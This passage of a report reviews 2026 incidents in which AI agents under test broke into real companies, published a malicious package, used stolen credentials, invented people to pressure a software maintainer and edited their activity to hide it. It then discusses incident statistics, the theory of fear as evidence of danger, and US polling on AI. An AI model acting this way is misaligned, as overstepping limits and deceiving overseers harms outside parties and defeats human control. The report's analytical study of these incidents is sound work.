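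In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. In all four, its recorded reasoning shows that it eventually identified the system as real but continued anyway. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

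In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download from. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

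In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic points out that only its newest model stopped. That would be encouraging if newer models generally behaved better, but each model faced a different exercise, which could explain the difference. Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident.

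### What 10 runs out of 122 can tell

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July, it tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

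In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the challenge. It invented several people to vouch for the code and pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people, and left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The maintainer rejected the code. According to material from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026), a member of the public tried out the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of harm.

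This activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and other people the agents had affected.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. With so few runs, the true rate under these conditions could be quite different. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

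(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For all 122 runs, the interval is 4.5 to 14.4 percent. But the models differ a good deal, so the average depends on which ones AISI ran most.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9 percent | 11.4 to 35.2 percent |
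| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9 percent | 0.5 to 14.5 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent | 0 to 8.0 percent |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2 percent | 4.5 to 14.4 percent |

These intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to between about 4 and 18 percent.

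A bigger problem is that the rate applies only to AISI's test. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight has not asked it to hack anything, and is normally using a product with its safeguards on. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. The rate varies widely even among hacking tests. In Anthropic's review it was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's figure is about one in 12. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts.

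OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. A reduction of that size would bring AISI's 8.2 percent below one run in 1,200, but this is only an illustration because the two tests used different exercises and counted different things.

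### How much human error explains

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising". The institute had given hacking agents an open internet connection and turned off the filters, so he expected them to attack real targets. People also made mistakes in each of the 2026 cases. OpenAI set impossible exercises, Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open, and some of AISI's prompts made the challenge seem to have no permitted solution. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

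This explanation accounts for much of what happened in Anthropic's incidents. A human security tester whose client gives him the wrong address may break into the wrong company in good faith. Anthropic therefore calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. The explanation fits the first incident less well, because Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying its target as real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed about the internet.

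The explanation is weaker for the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack even though they had recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as their developers want) as of security. AISI likewise found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

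OpenAI's records from May count against the idea that agents hack mainly because testers ask them to. One agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open without internet access. It tried to break through the restriction and failed. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file about proteins and left a note asking other agents to upload it. A third, looking for the same file, used a stranger's login credential that someone had exposed online. Nobody had asked any of them to hack, but they were in training, without all the safeguards of a finished product.

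An ordinary program that cannot open a file stops with an error message. Some of these agents instead tried to get around the missing file, so a small mistake by whoever set the task led to an attempted break-in. Developers can correct each mistake they learn about, but people will keep making new ones, especially as more firms use agents.

The amount of damage so far supports the view that the alarm is excessive. Knight's unintelligent software lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. The agents of 2026 took credentials and a limited amount of data, and no one has found any harm in AISI's case.

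Part of this was luck. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on alert people rather than on any technical barrier. The agents' goal also limited what they did. They could probably have deleted or altered data with the access they had at Hugging Face, but that would not have helped them with their exercises. Agents with a different goal could do far more harm with the same access.

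The incidents also led the developers to stop some work. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack. It later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and temporarily halted AI training, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

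### Who reports the incidents

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organizations whose agents caused them. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, but only OpenAI's records showed how it had begun. Anthropic's break-ins might have stayed unknown, since neither of the two victims it made contact with had noticed and Anthropic looked only after OpenAI's disclosure. Other developers may have similar cases in records they have never searched. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organization disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

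After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish a pattern across the industry. That is a fair reading. AISI's report adds more evidence that the risk is real than it does about an industry-wide pattern, because it tested models from the same two companies.

The record also covers tests much better than ordinary use. Testers keep logs of an agent's actions and reasoning and can search them afterwards, whereas a firm that uses an agent for bookkeeping may never read its logs. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar behavior outside tests. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if somebody had searched ordinary use as carefully as Anthropic searched its tests.

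Self-reporting affects the explanations as well as the count. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and had the right to remove unpublished information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the material because there was so much of it, and warn that the agents were often unreliable. They took no payment and say that OpenAI held back nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. But they also say they worried that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their wording decisions.

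METR has since called for deeper independent investigations, which would trace misconduct to the training that produced it and check whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. The Decoder reported that such an investigation could take weeks or months. Without independent searches, a rise in reported incidents could mean either that agents are misbehaving more often or that companies are looking harder.

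## When fear counts as evidence of danger

Nobody has good records of how AI agents behave in ordinary use, so some people treat widespread fear of AI as a sign that the public may have noticed a real danger. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether fear is good evidence of danger, mostly in relation to nuclear power, chemicals and waste dumps.

### Fear as a guide to what matters

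The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known defense of fear in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). Earlier philosophers had tended to see fear as a hindrance to the mind, according to *Methodological and Ontological Foundations of Fear Heuristics in H. Jonas’s Ethics* (2020). Jonas made fear the foundation of responsibility. He worried that technology had given people the power to change the whole planet, while their ability to predict the results lagged behind. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he had already argued that this gap creates a moral duty to learn as much as possible about the consequences.

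Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding something out. He thought that people recognize evil more easily than good and often learn what they value only when they might lose it. Someone may never think about the privacy of his letters until he imagines a stranger reading them. Jonas therefore asked people to picture the long-term effects of a technology, including the worst ones, and then to let themselves feel an appropriate fear. Feeling that fear takes effort, because many of the victims would be people not yet born.

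This kind of fear is a reaction to an imagined outcome, so it can't be evidence that the outcome is likely. Someone horrified by the thought of AI making every important decision has learned that he values self-government, but not how likely that outcome is.

When the stakes are high enough, Jonas wanted people to give more weight to a forecast of doom than to a forecast of bliss. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books quotes his strictest rule, which forbids anyone to gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", because humanity, unlike a person's own money, is not his to bet. Jonas was more willing to accept great risks to prevent a disaster than to improve a life that was already tolerable. His rule would forbid a company to accept a small chance of human extinction in exchange for cures for most diseases. The rule is hard to apply because it sets no threshold for how likely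 extinction must be before an action counts as a gamble, and someone with enough imagination can link almost any powerful technology to extinction.

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends emotions for a different reason in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018). Engineers often define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By that definition, a factory that endangers only its owners, who live beside it, can be as risky as one that endangers poor neighbors who never agreed to the risk and get none of the profit. Roeser argues that emotions such as fear, indignation and sympathy help people notice the moral difference between the two, because these emotions respond to fairness and consent. She accepts that emotions can mislead, so she wants people to examine them and to let one correct another, as sympathy for strangers can correct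 a selfish fear.

Many people might object to AI companies for Roeser's reason, since a few firms are taking a risk on behalf of everyone. But this objection is nearly as strong when the chance of disaster is 1 percent as when it is 10 percent, so it can't help anyone work out which figure is right.

### Dread, the unknown and signal value

The American psychologist Paul Slovic studied what makes people afraid. His *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new each one was and whether people chose to expose themselves to it. Many of these ratings were correlated, so Slovic and his colleagues could reduce most of the variation to two factors. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them, and high on unknown risk if it seems new, hard to observe, poorly understood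 by science and slow to show its effects. Dread risk was the better predictor of how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard.

When Slovic's team had people rank the risk of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first. Experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, while the other groups' rankings did not. The other groups could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, so their rankings did not simply reflect ignorance. Their broader idea of risk included how bad the worst accident could be. Slovic thought such concerns were legitimate and that experts often left them out.

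He has a point, because a count of past deaths omits any disaster that has not happened yet. But some characteristics that frighten people, such as newness, reflect how little they know about a hazard rather than how much harm it does. Loss of control over AI would score high on almost every item in both factors. People would therefore probably fear it whether the danger was large or small, so their fear is less useful for judging how large the danger is.

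Slovic also explained why a small accident can cause great alarm. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody, yet it brought stricter regulation and turned many people against nuclear power, whereas a train crash that kills dozens may change very little. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, says that one of the most perplexing problems in the study of risk is why events that experts consider minor can have such large effects on society. Slovic attributes these effects to an accident's signal value, which is what it suggests about the chance of further or worse accidents, separate from the damage it did.

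A strong reaction to a small accident can be rational when a technology is new, because people have little other evidence of how dangerous it is. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the yearly chance of an accident by adding 1 to the number of years with an accident and dividing the result by the total number of years plus 2. For a new technology with no accident in 10 years, the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. If it has an accident in its 11th year, the estimate nearly doubles to 2/13, or 15.4 percent. For an old technology with 100 accidents in 1,000 plant-years, the estimate is 10.1 percent, and one more accident raises it only to 10.2 percent.

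The attack on Hugging Face did little damage but had a high signal value because nobody had years of records on large groups of agents to compare it with. Its signal value also depends partly on its cause, since people can learn less about agents in ordinary use from an attack that could happen only in a badly designed test.

### Fear that ignores the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of fear as a guide to policy. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people respond to how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

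He relied partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They typically offered $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, people offered $1, and for a 99 percent chance they offered $18, which is close to what the odds justify. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so the $7 people offered was about 70 times too much.

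Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report a similar result for arsenic in drinking water. When they described the resulting cancer vividly, people would pay the same to remove the risk even if it was 10 times as large. They also found that people asked for as much money to accept a 1 percent chance of a shock as to accept a certain one.

These results make it hard to infer the probability of a danger from how much people fear it. If people are about equally afraid at 1 percent and at 99 percent, an observer who knows only how afraid they are can't tell which probability they face. However, the experimenters stated the odds as numbers, and people may be better at reacting to signs of danger, such as a growl heard on a hike, than to percentages.

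Insensitivity to odds can also make people too calm. Sunstein writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves if somebody reminds them of cases where things went wrong. Without such reminders, they may neglect a danger that is quite likely. So if AI seems harmless to someone who can't think of an AI disaster, his calm is also poor evidence of how dangerous it is.

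In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concluded that sensible law should follow statistical evidence and not ordinary people. His 2005 book, *Laws of Fear*, develops the idea and recommends giving more authority to experts who are shielded from politics and weigh costs against benefits. This is good advice for a pesticide that millions of people have already eaten, but it is less helpful for loss of control over AI, because the experts have no statistics on the worst outcomes and disagree about how likely they are.

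### How alarm spreads

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a whole society can come to believe in a danger on very little evidence. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. An availability cascade begins when a striking event gets people talking. Some people who know little believe in the danger because others seem to, which is an informational cascade. Others have doubts but go along in public to avoid disapproval, which is a reputational cascade. The talk makes examples easier to remember, so the danger seems more likely, and people talk about it even more.

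Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed the finding but said the levels were not threatening.

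In June 1978, newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, who lived in the area. She went door to door, organized her neighbors and urged them to report every symptom, even a few extra pimples. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneur" for someone who starts or feeds a cascade in this way. In August, the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close re-election race, agreed to move 239 families. Anyone who questioned the evidence risked being accused of helping with a cover-up.

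In 1980 somebody leaked a study that found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and the New York Times put it on its front page before other scientists had reviewed it. Reviewers later rejected the study as flawed, but by then President Carter had ordered the relocation of another 700 families. That year Congress also passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, for which it had set aside $13.6 billion by 1994. Yet follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody has proved that the contamination posed a significant risk.

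A danger that has not been proved may still be real. A few hundred families are too few to reveal a modest rise in a rare disease, and moving them away ended whatever exposure they had. But the case shows that public alarm can grow much faster than the evidence.

A crowd's opinion can contain very little evidence, as a simple model shows. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person has a private hunch about it that is right two times out of three. People announce their opinions one after another, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hunch. If the first two people both say "danger", the third will agree even if their own hunch is "safe", because two hunches outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after them, so a thousand people may agree on the basis of two hunches. If there is no danger, a crowd following these rules will still end up alarmed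 one time in five.

The crowd is right more often than any one member, so adopting its view is not foolish, but it would be a mistake to count the opinions of a thousand members as a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. He introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary". Kuran and Sunstein are more careful, saying that campaigns to spread alarm often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking, which does kill people. Businesses can also be availability entrepreneurs, for example when they publicize a few enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits.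 Showing that the fear of AI spread through a cascade would therefore explain why so many people share it, but would not show that it is false.

### Errors of fact or differences in values

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied to Sunstein's view in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They accused him of treating people as "irrational weighers" who try to add up costs and benefits and do it badly. They saw people as "cultural evaluators", whose beliefs about a risk reflect their ideas of a good society, and called this cultural cognition. For example, someone who distrusts big business will probably find its factories dangerous, while someone who admires enterprise will probably find them safe. This explains why the public and experts alike often split into camps over a risk. If people were merely bad at arithmetic, they would have less reason to split along political lines.

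Kahan and colleagues concluded that handing decisions to experts corrects mistakes but also removes the public's values from the law. Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is mostly one more limit on people's ability to reason. He wrote that officials should respect what people value but may ignore their factual errors, whatever the cause. Kahan and Slovic replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that a democracy cannot so easily dismiss popular views of risk when values shape both those views and the views of experts.

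Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues spent the next decade testing Sunstein's answer. If careless thinking caused polarization, careful thinkers should agree more. According to Kahan's summary in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most divided over climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. In one experiment, people who were good with numbers did well at reading a table about a skin cream. When the same figures described a gun ban, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics.

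These findings count against Sunstein's claim that better reasoning would remove the disagreement, but they don't show that fear is evidence of danger. If people fear a technology because it offends their values, they might fear it just as much if it were harmless. Kahan and colleagues defend the public's right to a say in decisions about risk, but a person can accept that right and still doubt that the public knows how large the risk is. The same doubt applies to people whose values make them confident that AI is safe.

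### Putting fear into Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate of probability. In this case, the evidence is that people are afraid of a technology. The rule needs a prior, which is the estimate made before considering the fear. It also needs to know how often people fear technologies that are dangerous and how often they fear technologies that are harmless:

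P(danger given fear) = P(danger) × P(fear if dangerous) / [P(danger) × P(fear if dangerous) + P(harmless) × P(fear if harmless)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and people fear 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 40 percent of the harmless ones. They then fear 80 dangerous technologies and 360 harmless ones, so about 18 percent of the technologies they fear are dangerous. Learning that people fear a technology nearly doubles the estimated chance that it is dangerous, from a prior of 10 percent, though it is still probably harmless.

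Fear is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more common when the danger is real. If 100 of 1,000 technologies were dangerous, and people feared 80 percent of both the dangerous and the harmless ones, they would fear 80 dangerous technologies and 720 harmless ones. A feared technology would then have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the same as any technology in the group.

| Share of dangerous technologies people fear | Share of harmless technologies people fear | Chance of danger if people are afraid | Chance of danger if they are not |
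|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 47 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 80 percent | 40 percent | 18 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 40 percent | 80 percent | 5 percent | 25 percent |

All the figures are invented, and the 10 percent prior is unrelated to Hinton's estimate for AI. In the last row, people tend to fear the wrong things, so danger is slightly less likely when they are afraid and more likely when they are calm.

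Slovic's and Sunstein's findings suggest that people may often fear harmless technologies, because newness and vivid stories can frighten them even when there is little danger. Kahan's findings suggest that it matters who is afraid. A person who distrusts all large companies would probably fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, so his fear is weak evidence of danger. Someone who dislikes regulation and has welcomed every earlier technology rarely fears harmless ones, so his fear of AI would be stronger evidence. Likewise, reassurance is better evidence of safety when it comes from someone who usually worries.

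No one knows how often the public fears dangerous technologies or how often it fears harmless ones. History gives some idea of how often people fear harmless ones, but historians remember famous scares better than quiet acceptance, and AI may differ from any earlier technology.

### Fear copied from company leaders

Suppose Amodei would be twice as likely to warn about AI if it were dangerous as if it were not. With a prior of 10 percent, his warning raises the chance of danger to about 18 percent. Millions of people then hear the warning and become afraid. If they are taking his word for it, they will be just as afraid if he is wrong as if he is right, so their fear adds no further evidence and the chance of danger stays at about 18 percent.

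Someone who counted the public's fear as a second, independent warning of the same strength would wrongly put the probability of danger at 31 percent. If they counted 10 such warnings, including Amodei's, they would be 99 percent sure, even though they still had only one person's judgement to go on.

Most cases are less clear-cut. A programmer who heard Amodei's warning may also have watched an AI agent delete her files, and in that case her fear is partly new evidence. Listeners who check warnings and sometimes reject them also add a little evidence when they accept one. The leaders are not fully independent of one another either, since they read about the same incidents and talk to each other. When Altman agreed with Amodei, he may have been drawing on what his own company had seen, or partly following Amodei.

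Double counting can happen with incidents too. Someone who has already read the reports on the Hugging Face attack should not raise his estimate of the danger again just because the attack frightened other people, since they are reacting to evidence he already has. Similarly, if people feel calm about AI only because Huang does, their calm is not independent evidence that AI is safe.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

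A person doesn't need to be sure of a danger to act on it. Suppose a precaution costs C and is certain to prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking if this is more than C, or in other words if

p > C / L

If the precaution costs $1 billion and the loss would be $20 billion, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1/20, or 5 percent. The 10 percent prior in the example already exceeds that threshold. The expected loss is $2 billion, so spending $1 billion to prevent it is right even without counting public fear as evidence, and proving that the public is irrational would not change the decision.

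Fear changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. If the same precaution cost $3 billion, the threshold would be 15 percent. A prior of 10 percent would be too low to justify it, but fear would raise the probability to 18 percent, which would be enough. At a cost of $1 billion, the prior would justify the precaution, but calm would lower the probability to 3.6 percent, which would be too low.

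The rule assumes that the precaution always prevents the loss. If it works only half the time, the loss must be twice as probable to justify taking it, so the threshold in the first example rises from 5 to 10 percent. If it works one time in four, the threshold is 20 percent, and even the 18 percent probability is too low.

The rule also breaks down if the precaution has dangers of its own. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that this is the normal case, because there are risks on all sides and nobody can take precautions against all of them at once. People feel cautious when they guard against the danger that comes most easily to mind, and they may not notice the one they are creating. If a precaution brings a chance q of some other loss M, it is worth taking only if

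p × L > C + q × M

Suppose the $1 billion precaution also brings a 10 percent chance of a $15 billion loss. Its expected cost rises to $2.5 billion, which is more than the $2 billion it is expected to save. Slowing AI down could delay a cure for a disease, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Risks like these are a problem for Jonas too, because his rule doesn't help when both using a technology and refusing it could end in catastrophe.

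The rule is little help if the loss is enormous, because the threshold is then too low for people to estimate reliably whether the probability exceeds it. A precaution that would do as much harm as a million deaths, but prevent the death of all eight billion people, would be worth taking if the chance of extinction were above one in 8,000, and nobody can tell whether the chance of extinction from AI is that high.

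The rule also assumes that the precaution must be taken now or never. If waiting a year would reveal whether the danger is real, and the precaution would still work then, waiting may be better than either acting now or ruling the precaution out. But if the harm could become irreversible within that year, waiting is also risky.

Finally, the rule adds up costs and losses without considering who bears them, an omission Roeser criticizes. Suppose a company would pay the full $1 billion for the precaution but bear only $2 billion of the $20 billion loss, with strangers bearing the rest. The company's threshold would be 50 percent, while the threshold for society as a whole would be 5 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, the company would expect to save money by skipping a precaution that everyone else has good reason to want.

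## What surveys show about the public and the experts

More Americans have a negative view of AI than a positive one. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, and this result held in all of them even though their questions differed.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asked in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have on the country over the next 10 years, first for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) and again in a second round of interviews in the summer. Ipsos, working for ABC News and the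 Washington Post, asked whether AI was good or bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
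| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55 percent | No such answer | 34 percent |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39 percent | 52 percent | 9 percent |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39 percent | 35 percent | 18 percent |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52 percent | 37 percent | 9 percent |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57 percent | No such answer | 42 percent |

The numbers of critics and supporters of AI depend heavily on whether a survey offers a middle answer. Critics outnumber supporters by almost six to one in Pew's survey, which offered one, but by only about four to three in Ipsos's, which did not. Many people will call AI good if they have to pick a side, but only 2 percent told Ipsos that it was "extremely good" for society, while 17 percent called it "extremely bad".

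Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on "U.S. competition with China", and 5 percent of respondents expected it to be positive. In Fox News' April survey, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 38 percent of voters thought AI helped the country compete with others. Some of Annenberg's respondents were probably judging the rivalry itself rather than whether AI helps the U.S. compete.

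All five pollsters in the table used probability samples, meaning they chose people at random, either by dialing random telephone numbers or by recruiting a panel mostly through letters to random addresses. Many other polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. CBS News and YouGov used one to question 2,051 adults in September. Pollsters can weight the answers to give the sample the right mix of ages and races, but weighting can't correct for a difference nobody measured. For example, people who fill in online polls may be more comfortable with technology than other people, which would matter in a poll about AI.

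Some people on opt-in panels also click through without reading the questions. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3 percent did. Opt-in polls are often roughly right about common opinions but can be badly wrong about rare ones, and their published margins of error do not cover this kind of mistake.

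### What people fear

In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans which of two dangers concerned them more. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a second Quinnipiac release, reports that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most people are therefore closer to seeing AI as a weapon that people use than as a threat that acts on its own.

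The question made people rank the two dangers, so the 52 percent may also worry about agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using it to harm others. Quinnipiac's random sample gave the same order, which makes the opt-in result easier to believe. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

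Quinnipiac's question also didn't specify which humans it meant, so respondents could have been thinking of hackers, foreign governments, their own government or the companies that make AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51 percent opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. Among the youngest adults, 69 percent were opposed and 24 percent were in favor. Opponents share the concern of critics who point to the Israeli army's use of Lavender.

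When pollsters offer a list of everyday matters, people worry mostly about privacy, children and work. Annenberg found that 69 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security over the next 10 years. The figure was 61 percent for children's safety online, 58 percent for jobs, and 51 percent for the accuracy of news. Medical research was the main exception, with 57 percent expecting AI to help it and only 16 percent expecting harm.

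Ipsos asked in October which outcomes carried a "high risk". AI hacking secure computer systems came first, at 73 percent, followed by the loss of many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent) and greater inequality (54 percent). Hacking was also the only danger on the list that AI agents had already caused by accident, although many respondents may have been thinking of criminals using AI.

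Fear about jobs has grown quickly. In March, 70 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025. The share who told Pew that AI would reduce jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Yet only 30 percent of workers told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48 percent were not concerned at all.

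These answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in 10, everyone would be right to expect fewer jobs, and nine workers in 10 would be right to expect to keep theirs. The same gap appears in answers to broader questions, where much of the worry about AI is for other people or the country. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40 percent called generative AI, which produces text and images, very or extremely risky for society, and 23 percent called it that risky for themselves.

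Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about their fears. In 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Both fears are about institutions, and neither requires an AI that acts on its own. Chapman conducted the survey in the spring, before any of the summer's incidents were public.

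The main dissent comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, which reports that 42 percent of voters expect AI to be more helpful in the future and 39 percent expect it to be more harmful. It also reports that fewer voters say AI makes them feel worried than three years ago. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* instead found that worry had risen, with 63 percent of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years before. Like other Americans, the voters the foundation surveyed leaned toward economic disruption over loss of human control as the greater worry.

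### How many people expect extinction

The share of Americans who fear that AI will wipe out humanity ranges from a quarter to three quarters, depending on the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument, and *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) covers one that the firm Public First ran for Politico.

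| Poll in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73 percent |
| Public First, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63 percent |
| Ipsos, October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33 percent |
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 percent |

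A person could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the last. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent has good reason to be concerned but doesn't think extinction is likely. So Quinnipiac's 73 percent doesn't measure how many Americans expect a catastrophe, and some people outside the 27 percent who do expect one are also worried.

Public First's total includes 17 percent who said AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. That figure deserves more caution than the rest, because careless clicking in online polls distorts the results for extreme answers most.

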